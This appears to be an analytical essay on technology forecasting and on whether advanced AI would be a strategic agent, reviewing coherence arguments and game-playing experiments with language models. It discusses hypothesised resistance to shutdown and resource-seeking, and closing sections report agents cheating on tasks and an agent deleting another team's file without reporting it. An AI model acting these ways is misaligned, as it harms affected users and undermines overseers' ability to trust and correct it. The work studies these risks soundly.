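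A forecaster can start by asking whether an overlooked possibility would be another step that a plan requires, which would make the forecast too optimistic, or another route to the goal, which would make it too pessimistic. If a plan has five independent steps, each with a 90 percent chance of being finished on time, the whole plan has a 59 percent chance. A sixth step that nobody has thought of, with the same chance, lowers this to 53 percent. If a goal can instead be reached by any one of three independent routes, each with a 30 percent chance of working within ten years, there is a 66 percent chance that at least one works. A fourth route that nobody has thought of, with a 20 percent chance, raises this to 73 percent.

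A tunnel under a particular river is close to a pure plan. Cheaper solar electricity is a goal that can be reached through better silicon, thinner wafers or larger factories. Flyvbjerg's figures show a similar contrast, with average cost overruns of about 120 percent for nuclear power stations and 1 percent for solar farms. He attributes the difference to repetition, because a solar farm consists of thousands of identical panels and its builders soon learn what can go wrong. Most transformative technologies combine plan and goal. There may be several ways to make a fusion reactor work, but once a company has chosen one, it has to build a very large and complicated machine.

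The record of past forecasts does not support adding years to every forecast. In the study for the US Department of Defense, events came earlier than forecast about as often as they came later. The forecasters of 2022 expected cheap green hydrogen and carbon removal too soon, so extra years would have improved those forecasts. But extra years would have made their AI forecasts worse, as well as forecasts about the famous mathematical problems that AI solved in 2026.

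Adding time can also count the same delays twice. A forecaster who lists the steps of a plan and adds up their durations has left out every surprise, and needs to add some time for them. But a trend in the price of solar panels already includes the effects of the shortages, bankruptcies and failed experiments of the years it covers. Flyvbjerg's preferred method, which ignores a project's details and looks at how long similar ones took, also includes past delays. Forecasters should add time to these only if they have reason to expect more trouble than in the past.

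When forecasters do not know whether surprises will speed up or delay a technology, widening the range of dates is better than moving the forecast later. Suppose a forecaster expects a technology in 20 years, with a typical error of a factor of 1.25 either way. If errors follow the usual bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the technology arrives within ten years is about 1 in 1,000. Adding ten years to the forecast to allow for the unknown makes this chance even smaller. Widening the typical error to a factor of 2 keeps the middle of the forecast at 20 years but raises the chance of arrival within ten years to 16 percent, with an equal chance that it takes more than 40. A government preparing for the technology would act quite differently on the later forecast than on the wider one, although both forecasters could say they had allowed for the unknown.

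### Does every decision imply a probability?

Some writers think forecasters should not put numbers on such matters at all. Deutsch rejects probabilities for anything that depends on new knowledge. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, who wrote *The Black Swan* (2007), objects mainly to relying on estimates for rare events with extreme effects. A disaster with a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year will be absent from a century of records about 90 percent of the time, and one with a 1 in 10,000 chance will be absent about 99 percent of the time. Forecasters can hardly tell the two apart from such records, yet the expected loss differs tenfold. Taleb would rather spend money on systems that can survive a shock than on predicting which shock will come.

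In *Radical Uncertainty* (2020), the economists John Kay and Mervyn King argue more broadly that a probability makes sense when people know the possible outcomes and have something like a frequency to go on, and that otherwise it makes ignorance look precise. They discuss President Obama's decision about whether to raid a house in Pakistan where Osama bin Laden might be living. His advisers' estimates of the probability that bin Laden was there ranged from below 50 percent to 95 percent. Kay and King think these numbers mostly confused the discussion, and that Obama needed to understand the situation and choose a plan that would be acceptable if bin Laden wasn't there.

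Bayesians usually reply that nobody can avoid probabilities by refusing to state them. Suppose a safety measure costs £10 million and would prevent a loss of £1 billion. Paying for it makes sense, on average, only if the chance of the loss is above 1 percent, so a government that declines is acting as if the chance were lower. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues along these lines about the risks of AI. It compares them with the risk to the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against the launch. Those engineers had no large trials to draw on either. Risk managers often have to derive rough and disputed probabilities from experts' qualitative judgements, and there is no alternative when doing nothing is one of the options. Taleb's advice to build resilience also requires such estimates, because resilience costs money. A city that can afford either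 a flood barrier or a stock of vaccines, but not both, needs some view of which it is more likely to need.

But the reply proves less than Bayesians often claim. Declining the safety measure shows that the government treats the chance as below 1 percent, not whether it believes the chance is 0.9 percent or 0.0009 percent, or has any settled belief at all. To get an exact number, one would have to offer the government a long series of bets and assume that it would always take one side or the other. But someone who knows little about fusion might pay up to 10p for a ticket worth £1 if a commercial fusion plant opens by 2040, and refuse to sell the same ticket for less than 40p. Between those prices the person would rather not bet, which isn't obviously irrational.

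Imprecise probabilities treat this behaviour as an accurate reflection of the person's belief, and represent that belief as a range, here from 10 to 40 percent, or more generally as a set of probability assignments. This suits the catch-all hypothesis particularly well, because nobody can say how probable the evidence would be if that hypothesis were true. Karni and Vierø describe a result by the economist Asen Kochov that is consistent with this approach. In his model, a person who knows that their picture of the world may be incomplete holds a set of probability assignments instead of one, and updates the set as the picture becomes more precise.

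A range of probabilities is often enough to act on. If every estimate of the chance of the £1 billion loss lies between 3 and 30 percent, the measure is worth its price on all of them, and the exact figure doesn't matter. If the estimates run from 0.2 to 5 percent, the range includes the 1 percent threshold, and the government needs a further rule, such as guarding against the worst case. Whatever it does will be consistent with some single probability, as the Bayesians said, but its attitude to ignorance will have determined the choice.

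Ranges are also harder to check than single probabilities. A Brier score is calculated from one number for each event, and a forecaster who always answers "somewhere between 0 and 100 percent" can never be wrong. Testing whether a forecaster has allowed enough for the unknown requires many forecasts that are precise enough to be wrong. That is a good reason to ask for a single number alongside the range, even from forecasters who have little confidence in it.

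## Does the theory of rational choice show that advanced AI would be a strategic agent?

Forecasting how advanced AI will behave requires a theory of agents that holds for designs nobody has built yet. Some writers on AI think that the theory of rational choice, the mathematics of choosing consistently, is one. In their view, an advanced AI would have to be a strategic agent, meaning one that pursues stable goals and chooses its actions by reasoning about how others will respond.

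Showing that advanced AI would be a strategic agent would help forecasters predict its behaviour. Money, computing power and its own survival would help an AI achieve almost any goal, so forecasters could expect a strategic agent to seek them without knowing how it worked or what its final goals were. In the same way, a spectator can expect Kasparov to win at chess without knowing what moves he will make.

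### What game theory predicts

A game, in the mathematical sense, consists of players, the actions open to each player, and the payoff that each receives from every combination of actions. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. Their payoffs depend on both choices:

| Choice of player 1 | Choice of player 2 | Payoff to player 1 | Payoff to player 2 |
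|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | 3 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 0 | 5 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 5 | 0 |
| Defect | Defect | 1 | 1 |

If player 2 cooperates, player 1 gets 5 by defecting and only 3 by cooperating. If player 2 defects, player 1 gets 1 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. Defecting is better for player 1 either way. The same holds for player 2, so both defect and get 1 each, although both would have got 3 by cooperating.

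A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of this game. The research agenda *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* uses the broader term "social dilemma" for games in which everyone does better if everyone cooperates, but rational individuals may defect. It suggests that AI could change such games, because machines may differ from people in how well they can commit to a promise, modify themselves and model each other.

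A player's payoffs are supposed to include everything the player cares about. To predict what an AI would do in a game, a forecaster therefore has to know that it maximises its payoffs and what those payoffs are. Rational choice theory bears mainly on whether an AI maximises its payoffs.

### The case for a strategic agent

The case begins with a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. It concerns preferences between lotteries, which are sets of outcomes with known probabilities, and uses four axioms:

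- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance of X to the same chance of Y when the rest of the lottery stays the same.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then it prefers some mixture of X and Z to Y, and prefers Y to some other mixture of X and Z.

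An agent satisfies all four axioms if and only if one can give each outcome a number, called its utility, such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility:

EU = Σ pᵢ × u(xᵢ)

Suppose a person prefers £100 to £40 and £40 to nothing. We can set the utility of £100 at 1 and the utility of nothing at 0. If the person is indifferent between £40 for certain and a 60 percent chance of £100, then £40 has a utility of 0.6. We can then use the theorem to predict a choice that nobody has observed. The person will take £40 rather than toss a coin for £100, because the coin toss has an expected utility of only 0.5.

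The theorem does not show why a machine should satisfy the axioms, and the usual argument that it should is the money pump. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay $1 for each improvement. It starts with A. A trader offers it C for A, then B for C, then A for B. The agent accepts every offer and ends up with A again, $3 poorer. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) examines arguments of this kind for each axiom. The agent in these arguments knows in advance what choices it will face, so its loss comes from the structure of its preferences rather than from ignorance.

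In 2007 and 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro used this reasoning to predict that an AI system able to rewrite its own program would detect that inconsistent preferences were wasting its resources, and would correct them. It would become an expected utility maximiser, whatever its initial design. Omohundro thought that without special precautions, even a robot built to play chess would resist being switched off and try to acquire more computing power, since both would help it win.

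Yudkowsky applied similar reasoning to any AI much more intelligent than people. If people could see that such an AI was throwing away something it wanted, the AI could presumably see it too and would stop. Its behaviour should therefore look coherent to people, as if it were maximising expected utility. Writers on AI call this kind of reasoning a coherence argument.

Another argument starts from what people want AI for. Customers often know what result they want but not how to get it, so they will pay for a system that can overcome obstacles on its own, including those created by other people. Developers keep the systems that do this well and abandon the rest. The main technique for training AI agents is reinforcement learning. It gives training an explicit objective by scoring an agent's actions with a number, as *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, points out.

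These arguments support claims of different strength. If the axioms and the money pump argument apply to every capable system, then an advanced AI *must* be a strategic agent. If they only describe losses that a system has some reason to avoid, then it *will tend to* become one. If customers and developers want strategic agents, then people *will build* them. A forecaster could ignore how people design advanced AI only if the first claim were proved.

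### Must a capable AI be a strategic agent?

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that any behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, a robot that twitches at random maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to each twitch at the moment the robot makes it, and 0 to everything else it could have done.

The same move can make the victim of a money pump count as rational. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) imagines an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get the apple back. Perhaps it wanted a banana at one o'clock, a carrot at two and an apple at three. People behave like this when they pay to fly to Paris and pay again to fly home. If an agent can assign utilities to whole histories in this way, the theorem rules out no behaviour, so it can't help forecast what an advanced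 AI would do.

The theorem does rule out some behavior if utility depends only on, say, which fruit the agent ends up with, but something else has to justify that restriction. Defenders of coherence arguments reply that training does. A system graded on results scores worse when it makes circular trades, so training should remove any tendency to make them. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* similarly accepts that Shah's argument is technically sound but argues that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. The reply about training is a good one, but it makes the conclusion depend on what developers choose to grade, so the mathematics alone is no longer enough. Shah himself thought that people would probably build goal-directed systems.

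Even an AI that cares about ordinary outcomes needs a reason to satisfy the axioms. *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) examines the theorems that people cite and finds none that shows an agent must maximise expected utility or risk losing out by its own standards. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is not about losses. The "Dutch book" results describe agents who accept bets that are sure to lose, but they concern degrees of belief and place no limits on preferences. The complete class theorem also concerns avoidable losses, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

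Omohundro said he had derived expected utility from a lack of vulnerabilities, but Thornley finds that he overlooked the axioms of completeness and continuity. As a result, he mistook the absence of preference cycles for transitivity. An agent that prefers A to B and B to C, but cannot compare A with C, has no cycle for a trader to exploit, yet its preferences are not transitive.

Thornley doubts the completeness axiom most, because an agent can lack a preference between two things without being indifferent between them. Improving one of them slightly reveals the difference. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will take whichever pot gets an extra dollar, but someone who cannot choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose when the egg comes with a dollar. No utility function can represent this lack of preference, because it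 would have to give the egg and the album the same utility, and the extra dollar would then make the egg preferable.

A trader can try to exploit the gap in two steps. The trader first offers the album for the agent's egg. The agent has no preference against the swap, so it may accept. The trader then offers to return the egg in exchange for the album and a dollar. The agent has no preference against this either, but if it accepts, it has the egg again and is a dollar poorer.

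The agent can avoid losing money by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. When it took the album, it turned down the egg. The egg minus a dollar is worse than the egg, so it refuses the second trade and keeps the album. This rule does not make it act against its preferences, since it never preferred the egg minus a dollar to the album.

Thornley's proof that this rule always works assumes that the agent knows what offers are coming. In practice, a person may turn down a job and then find only worse ones, all of which the rule would forbid. Thornley would attribute this loss to the person's ignorance of the future, not to a fault in their preferences. That seems right, and it is enough to show that an agent can avoid money pumps for completeness without maximising expected utility. This also weakens Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms, which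 assume that preferences are complete.

Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness succeeds if the purpose is only to model an AI's behaviour. Someone who saw the agent take the album and refuse the egg minus a dollar could describe it as valuing the egg and the album equally. But if the trader offered the egg plus a dollar for the album, an agent that valued the two equally would have to accept, whereas an agent with a gap might accept or refuse. An observer could find a utility function that fits either choice, but only after the agent had made it, which is too late to help forecast that choice.

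An AI might have a preferential gap between being switched off today and being switched off next week, so that it prefers neither. It might then not give up anything to get the extra week. If so, the forecast that strategic agents resist being switched off would be wrong about this AI.

Bales finds a gap in the argument for continuity too. An agent might dread some outcome so much that it would pay a penny to avoid a 10 percent chance of it, and would also pay a penny to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance. This violates continuity and may be unwise, but it is not a sure loss, since the agent gets a slightly smaller risk for its penny.

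Even an expected utility maximiser need not be a strategic agent. It could treat people like the weather, predicting what they will do without considering how they react to its actions. A very capable system would probably notice that people react, because this affects its results, but that follows from its knowledge of the world and not from the axioms of rational choice.

### Would it tend to become one?

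A cost that does not force an AI to be consistent might still push it in that direction. Bales accepts that people, market selection and AI itself will all put great effort into making AI systems more competent, but doubts that this will make them immune to money pumps. Companies also face fierce competition, yet many of their boards decide by majority vote. Suppose three directors rank three plans as follows:

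| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Z | X | Y |
| Bob | X | Y | Z |
| Carol | Y | Z | X |

A three-member board can prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, each by two votes to one. Such preferences make a money pump possible, but boards do not seem to suffer much from this. An exploiter would have to know the preferences, want to take advantage of them and be able to supply the goods. People who cheat companies mostly use false information, threats or better knowledge of the market, and consistent preferences do not protect against those. An AI might gain more from learning to recognise fraud than from removing the last inconsistency in its preferences.

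Correcting an inconsistency also has a drawback by the agent's own standards. The agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A might break the cycle by building a successor that prefers A to C. The successor would then pay to swap C for A, which its maker, which prefers C, would regard as paying to become worse off. Omohundro's self-improving system would therefore have a reason not to make the correction as well as a reason to make it.

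Perfect consistency also takes too much computing. An agent with ten options at each of 20 steps has 10²⁰ courses of action to compare, and a computer that checked a billion of them every second would need more than 3,000 years. The classical picture assumes unlimited computing, which *Math for AI safety* describes as a serious drawback. The paper also presents a different view of agents as active predictors. Bales concludes that AI systems will probably come closer to maximising expected utility than they otherwise would, particularly where someone is likely to exploit them, but not necessarily very close.

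Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues against Shah that there is a pressure of this kind. She agrees that any behaviour fits some utility function, but thinks it matters whether the behaviour fits the preferences the agent actually has. She compares two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy to stay there, while the other cannot agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but the second couple has a reason to change something and will probably drive off eventually. Similarly, an AI with conflicting preferences gets less of what it wants than it could, which gives the AI or its makers a reason to resolve the conflict.

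She expects the reformed agent to resemble the old one but to waste less. An agent that used to be indifferent to buying a red ball at any price from ten to fifteen blue balls will probably settle on a price of about twelve. It is much less likely to start wanting one exact sequence of purchases, which Shah's examples would allow. An agent that stops working against itself also has more effect on the world. A company that keeps switching between three chief executives with different plans will achieve less than it would under any one of them.

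AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), written mainly by Grace, describes when this pressure would change an agent. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency, and the likely losses must be large enough to be worth its attention. It must also treat those losses as a reason to become consistent, and be able to change its own preferences. The pressure may often be too weak to matter. Grace observes that it has not made humans consistent in hundreds of thousands of years, although humans cannot rewrite their brains as a future AI might rewrite its program.

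Shah agreed with much of this. He accepted that coherence arguments can explain how a system with weak goals comes to have strong ones, and said he had been disputing the earlier step, from being intelligent to having any goals at all.

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, objected that nobody knows what it means for a real agent to maximise expected utility. He compared utility to the health points of a video game character, who dies when the points run out. One could prove theorems about health points, such as that having more is always better. Real people also die from too much damage, but this does not show they have health points. Ngo thought Grace had no satisfactory way to identify an agent's preferences except through its behaviour, and relying on behaviour would bring back Shah's problem.

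Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, replied that health points would be a great discovery if they showed doctors how to decide which casualties to treat first. Ngo accepted that they might help with that, but expected them to mislead anyone trying to build an artificial liver. A forecaster's task is more like the doctor's, because a rough model is good enough if it predicts well. But doctors could check whether patients with few points die more often, and forecasters can't yet test a model of advanced AI that way. Grace's argument indicates which way an AI's preferences are likely to change, but not how strongly or how fast, so it cannot support a forecast of how any particular AI will behave.

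### The evidence from people

In 2024, participants on the online forum LessWrong debated the stronger claim that any AI able to optimise the world on its own, as people can, would necessarily be well approximated as a game-theoretic agent. A critic objected that people do not seem to be agents of that sort. The claim's defender replied that they are whenever they act powerfully. The defender argued that people who care only about accumulating resources, with no vices or competing values to distract them, tend to gain power steadily, while those who change their passions every day tend not to achieve them.

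The critic replied that single-minded people do not control most of the world's resources, and that people who care about wealth but still find time for golf seem to do about as well. Neither side gave any figures, and the defender admitted that they had meant to review the research but had not yet done so. Impressions of successful people are also weak evidence, because it is easy to forget those who pursued power single-mindedly and ended up bankrupt or in prison.

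The critic had a better argument about preferences over how one acts. Many people prefer not to lie even when they are confident that lying would help them and nobody would find out. Someone who wants to be very rich can refuse to murder anyone and lose hardly anything by it, without working out the sum for which a murder would be worthwhile. An agent known for pursuing its goals by any means will also have trouble finding partners, so competition may favour agents with visible scruples.

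Another participant agreed that such scruples exist, but replied that an agent would be fairly useless if its immediate preferences always decided what it did. Concern for future results lets an agent get past obstacles that nobody foresaw. This participant also warned that an AI could easily learn a less reassuring rule, such as being honest only with people who can detect a lie.

The critic's argument is a stronger objection to the claim that advanced AI would be ruthless than to the claim that it would be strategic. A chess player who would never cheat still tries to win and thinks about the opponent's reply. Scruples change the payoffs. Suppose each player in the prisoner's dilemma feels discomfort worth 3 points when betraying a partner who cooperates. Defecting against a cooperator is then worth 2 instead of 5, which is less than the 3 from cooperating. Mutual cooperation becomes a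 Nash equilibrium, but mutual defection remains one too, because defecting against a defector still gets 1 instead of 0. The players are as strategic as before, yet game theory no longer predicts a single result. To predict the result, a forecaster would have to know how strong the scruples were and what each player expected the other to do.

### Will people build strategic agents?

Drexler, whose designs for molecular factories started the argument with Smalley, proposed in a 2019 report that very advanced AI need not be an agent. In his model, called comprehensive AI services, people would have many separate systems, each doing a limited task such as translating a document, designing a circuit or checking a proof. Some of these services would help to develop new ones, so AI could speed up AI research without any one system having goals of its own. A route planner, for example, can find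 a better route than the driver could, but it does nothing to make the driver follow it.

Chess engines give this model some support. They have been much stronger than any human player for years, and none of them behaves like Omohundro's chess robot. They search only through moves on a board, so their options don't include actions such as seizing another computer. A system can therefore be extremely capable at a task, and even pursue a goal within it, without acting strategically in the wider world. It is harder to say whether separate services could do everything people want from advanced AI.

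The main objection to Drexler is that people would not leave the services separate. A company could connect a planning service to others that carry out the plan, check the result and ask for a new plan. The whole arrangement would then act as an agent even if none of its parts did, and it would work faster than a system that had to wait for a person to approve each step. Keeping a person in charge would help only if that person understood the plans, because someone who followed them blindly would just be another part of the system.

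Developers have so far moved in the direction Drexler's critics expected. By 2026 AI companies were selling agents and running them in large groups, such as the thousands that OpenAI set to work on the Navier-Stokes problem. Drexler's model partly fits these agents, since many of them work on a limited task and stop when it is finished. But people seem unlikely to avoid building agents just because separate services would be enough.

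The claim that people will build strategic agents is therefore better supported than the claim that any advanced AI must be one. It is also a more ordinary forecast, because it depends on what customers buy, what developers train and what governments allow. A new law or a serious accident could make it wrong.

It also leaves out what the agents would want. Bales argues that knowing an AI maximises expected utility doesn't help predict its actions unless one also knows something about its utility function, and that learning this may require knowledge of how developers train such systems. The forecaster had hoped to do without that knowledge. According to *Math for AI safety*, a theory that could predict an agent's effective utility function from its training would be an important advance. Until such a theory exists, people can find out what a trained system pursues only by examining and testing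 it.

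## Do today's AI systems behave like strategic agents?

Researchers have tested language models for stable goals and for reasoning about how others will respond, the two features of a strategic agent. To test the reasoning, they usually have models play games with known equilibria and compare the models' choices with those equilibria.

### Repeated games

Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, had five models play each other in 1,224 games of ten rounds each. The models are old (the strongest was GPT-4), but the results show how a model can make the right move without the reasoning behind it. In the prisoner's dilemma, when the other player defected once and then cooperated in every later round, GPT-4 kept defecting to the end.

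According to game theory, both players should defect throughout this game because they know which round is the last. Neither can punish a defection in round ten, so each does best to defect there. Cooperating in round nine then gains nothing in return, and the same argument applies to every earlier round. GPT-4 does not seem to have followed this argument. It did not change its play in the last round, or when the researchers varied the chance that the game would continue.

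GPT-4 did much worse in a game called Battle of the Sexes, in which a couple want to go out together but one prefers football and the other ballet. If they choose the same thing, the one who prefers it gets 10 points and the other gets 7. If they choose differently, neither gets anything. People often solve this by taking turns. When Akata and colleagues paired GPT-4 with a program that alternated between the two options, GPT-4 chose its own favourite every time, so it averaged 5 points a round instead of the 8.5 it would have earned by taking turns.

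When asked to predict the other player's next move, GPT-4 correctly predicted the alternation from round five onward. But it began taking turns itself only when the researchers made it state a prediction before each choice, an instruction that a strategic agent would not have needed.

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, tested whether models take account of the future. The models played a prisoner's dilemma in which each match had a fixed chance of ending after every round. The payoffs were the usual 3 points each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection and 5 for a lone defector. Suppose the opponent cooperates until someone defects and then always defects. If the chance of ending is 25 percent, a match lasts four rounds on average, so always cooperating earns an average of 12 points and always defecting earns 8. If the chance is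 75 percent, a match lasts 1.33 rounds on average, so always cooperating earns 4 points and always defecting earns 5.33. A player who wants points should therefore cooperate much less in the short matches.

Google's model did so and OpenAI's did not. The table shows how often each cooperated:

| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.2% | 87.6% |
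| 25% | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| 75% | 2.2% | 95.7% |

These matches were part of tournaments with 24 players, most of them simple programs, in which successful strategies gained copies after each phase. In the tournament with the shortest matches, Gemini grew from 2 copies to 16, while OpenAI's model had no copies left by the third phase. Both models had been prompted to maximise their total score. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once and used small models, but the gap between 2 and 96 percent is too wide to be explained by luck.

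### Skill and cooperation in newer models

By 2026 the best models played some games almost perfectly. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) used a program to invent betting games similar to poker, so that models could not have memorised the solutions. Twelve models played 50 of these games in more than 40,000 matches. Ten models played against a perfect opponent in the 27 games for which exact equilibria could be computed. The five strongest broke even, while the three weakest lost 0.88 chips a deal. For 99.1 percent of GPT-6 Astra's decisions, no other move would have done better against that opponent.

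A player can break even against a perfect opponent without playing perfectly. In rock-paper-scissors, someone who always plays rock will break even against an opponent who chooses at random, but will lose to anyone who notices. Equilibrium play in betting games also requires some randomness, for example in when to bluff, but the models typically did not randomise in the way required. The strongest models almost always gave the same answer to the same situation. In this game, even an opponent who knew their habits would have gained only about 0.06 chips a deal.

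The models were also better at responding to an opponent's known strategy than at guessing an unknown one. In a separate test, Shadarevian and colleagues had models play against fixed programs. Showing a model the opponent's program raised its winnings by about 0.7 chips a game. When models couldn't see the program, those that reasoned more about the opponent did not win more, though a single deal gives a player little information about the opponent.

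In games where players can gain by cooperating, the leading models differ enormously. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games. All of them came fairly close to the theoretical benchmarks in contests such as auctions, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 to 71.5 percent. People cooperate about 37 percent of the time in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas. Three of the models illustrate the range:

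| Model | Cooperated overall | After the other player cooperated | After the other player defected | In the last of ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 77.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% | under 2.7% |

Gemini 3 Pro behaved most like a textbook strategist. It cooperated more than half the time up to round nine, while a good reputation was still useful, and never in round ten. Affonso suggests that Claude cooperated to the end because it values cooperation for its own sake, but allows that it may not have applied the argument about the last round. A third explanation is that Claude mostly copied its opponent's previous move. If about 60 percent of its opponents cooperated in round nine, the copying rates in the table would produce the same 57 percent cooperation rate in round ten. These explanations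 lead to different forecasts of what Claude would do with more at stake, and the game cannot show which is right. The frontier models, including Claude Opus and Gemini 3 Pro, also played each combination of game and opponent only once.

Some departures from equilibrium may come from the human writing that models learn from. *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (2025) reports that suitably calibrated models reproduce the overall pattern of human choices in such games. Other departures improve the models' scores. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues told thirteen models that the other players were copies of themselves and let them choose once, without communicating. Two frontier models consistently scored above the Nash equilibrium. Equilibrium theory treats the players' choices as independent, but two copies given the same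 problem will probably choose alike. In the prisoner's dilemma, they would then get 3 points each if they cooperate and 1 point each if they defect, which favours cooperating. Forecasts based on the standard equilibrium would therefore be wrong about some groups of identical agents.

### A simulated nuclear crisis

Real conflicts have no payoff table. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the one it had announced. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

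The models bluffed and reasoned about what their opponents believed. None ever chose to accommodate the opponent or withdraw, even when losing, and threats led to escalation more often than to compliance. This is strong evidence that the models can reason strategically, but weaker evidence that they do so unprompted, because the rules required them to forecast the opponent's behavior every turn and gave them a ready-made way to deceive.

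Deadlines reversed the results. Against the other models, Claude won all six games without a deadline but only two of the six with one. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games and won six of eight with a deadline. The samples are small, and random accidents sometimes made a move more aggressive than the model had chosen. A strategic agent should also respond to a deadline, so the reversal does not show that either model was inconsistent. But anyone who had watched only the open-ended games would have taken GPT-5.2 for a passive player and badly mispredicted how it played under a deadline.

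*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes another limitation of experiments on strategic play: they typically test plain models that respond to a script, without the tools and extra reasoning steps that working agents have. The games also usually come with a goal. Shadarevian and colleagues told the models to maximise their chips, so good play showed that the models could pursue a goal they were given, not that they had goals of their own.

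### Are the goals stable?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) investigated whether AI models have goals of their own. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and repeatedly asked 23 models which of two events they would prefer. They then checked the answers for the kind of cycles that a money pump exploits. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three events, since two of the eight possible combinations of answers are cycles. In the largest models, the rate was below 1 percent. More capable models tended to have preferences that were more consistent and better described by a utility function.

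This is the best evidence so far that capable systems tend towards coherence. Some of the preferences were also alarming, including cases where a model valued AI systems above people. But Mazeika and colleagues measured consistency in averaged answers. They asked each question with the options in both orders and pooled the answers, so a model that always picked the first option would count as indifferent. Pooling is a sensible way to look for an underlying preference, but a model at work is given each choice in only one wording, and its individual choices may be less consistent than its averages. Stating a preference also has no consequences for a model, so its answers may not match what it would do.

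Wording can change what a model chooses in a game. Lorè and Heydari (2024), in *Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure*, presented the same games with different stories. When the prisoner's dilemma was a single encounter between friends, GPT-4 cooperated. It explained that, with no later chance to repair the friendship, this one choice would show how much trust there was. In game theory, a single encounter is a reason to defect. But Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4 stayed unforgiving when they relabelled the options, replaced points with dollars or presented the game as a cooking competition.

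Not every such shift is a sign of unstable goals. Most people would treat a friend differently from a stranger, which reflects a consistent preference about friends. A choice that depended on which option came first would be stronger evidence of unstable goals, because no sensible goal could explain it. A forecaster therefore needs to know which changes of wording change a model's answers, as well as how often the answers change.

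### Consistent and random errors

An agent that pursued the wrong goal would tend to fail in the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this idea to study how models fail. They ran models repeatedly on the same tasks and split the error into bias, the part that is the same on every run, and variance, the part that changes from run to run. With squared errors, their measure is:

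error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

Suppose the right answer is 100. A model that answers 110 every time has a bias of 10 and no variance, so its incoherence is 0. A model that answers 90 half the time and 110 the other half is right on average, so all of its error is variance and its incoherence is 1. Both models have an average squared error of 100.

Hägele and colleagues found that failures became more incoherent the longer a model spent reasoning and acting, across all the tasks and frontier models they measured. This counts against the view that present models patiently pursue a hidden goal, since such a goal should matter most on long tasks. Larger models were more coherent in some experiments and less coherent in others.

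However, incoherence is variance's share of the total error, so it can rise while a model improves. If squared bias falls from 80 to 5 and variance from 20 to 15, the total error falls by four fifths, but incoherence rises from 20 to 75 percent. The measure also does not show whether a model is pursuing a goal. A model that always confuses miles with kilometres errs consistently without having any goal, and a model with a hidden goal might pursue it differently on each run, which would look like random error on the task the researchers were grading.

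### Cheating at work

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, covering 20 models and 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports rates from 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one case, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report this.

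How often models cheat depends on their instructions. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models a set of cybersecurity problems and found that they cheated on 33 percent of attempts. A strict warning reduced the overall rate to 8.5 percent, but four models cheated more after being warned. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses another AI model to look for cheating and treats its figures as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases.

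Cheating does not by itself show that a model has a long-term strategy. Reinforcement learning reinforces whatever behavior earns a high score, so a model can learn to fool the grader without having any aim beyond the current task. A system with long-term aims might even cheat less, since getting caught could lead its developers to retrain it. A low cheating rate could therefore reflect either honesty or caution.

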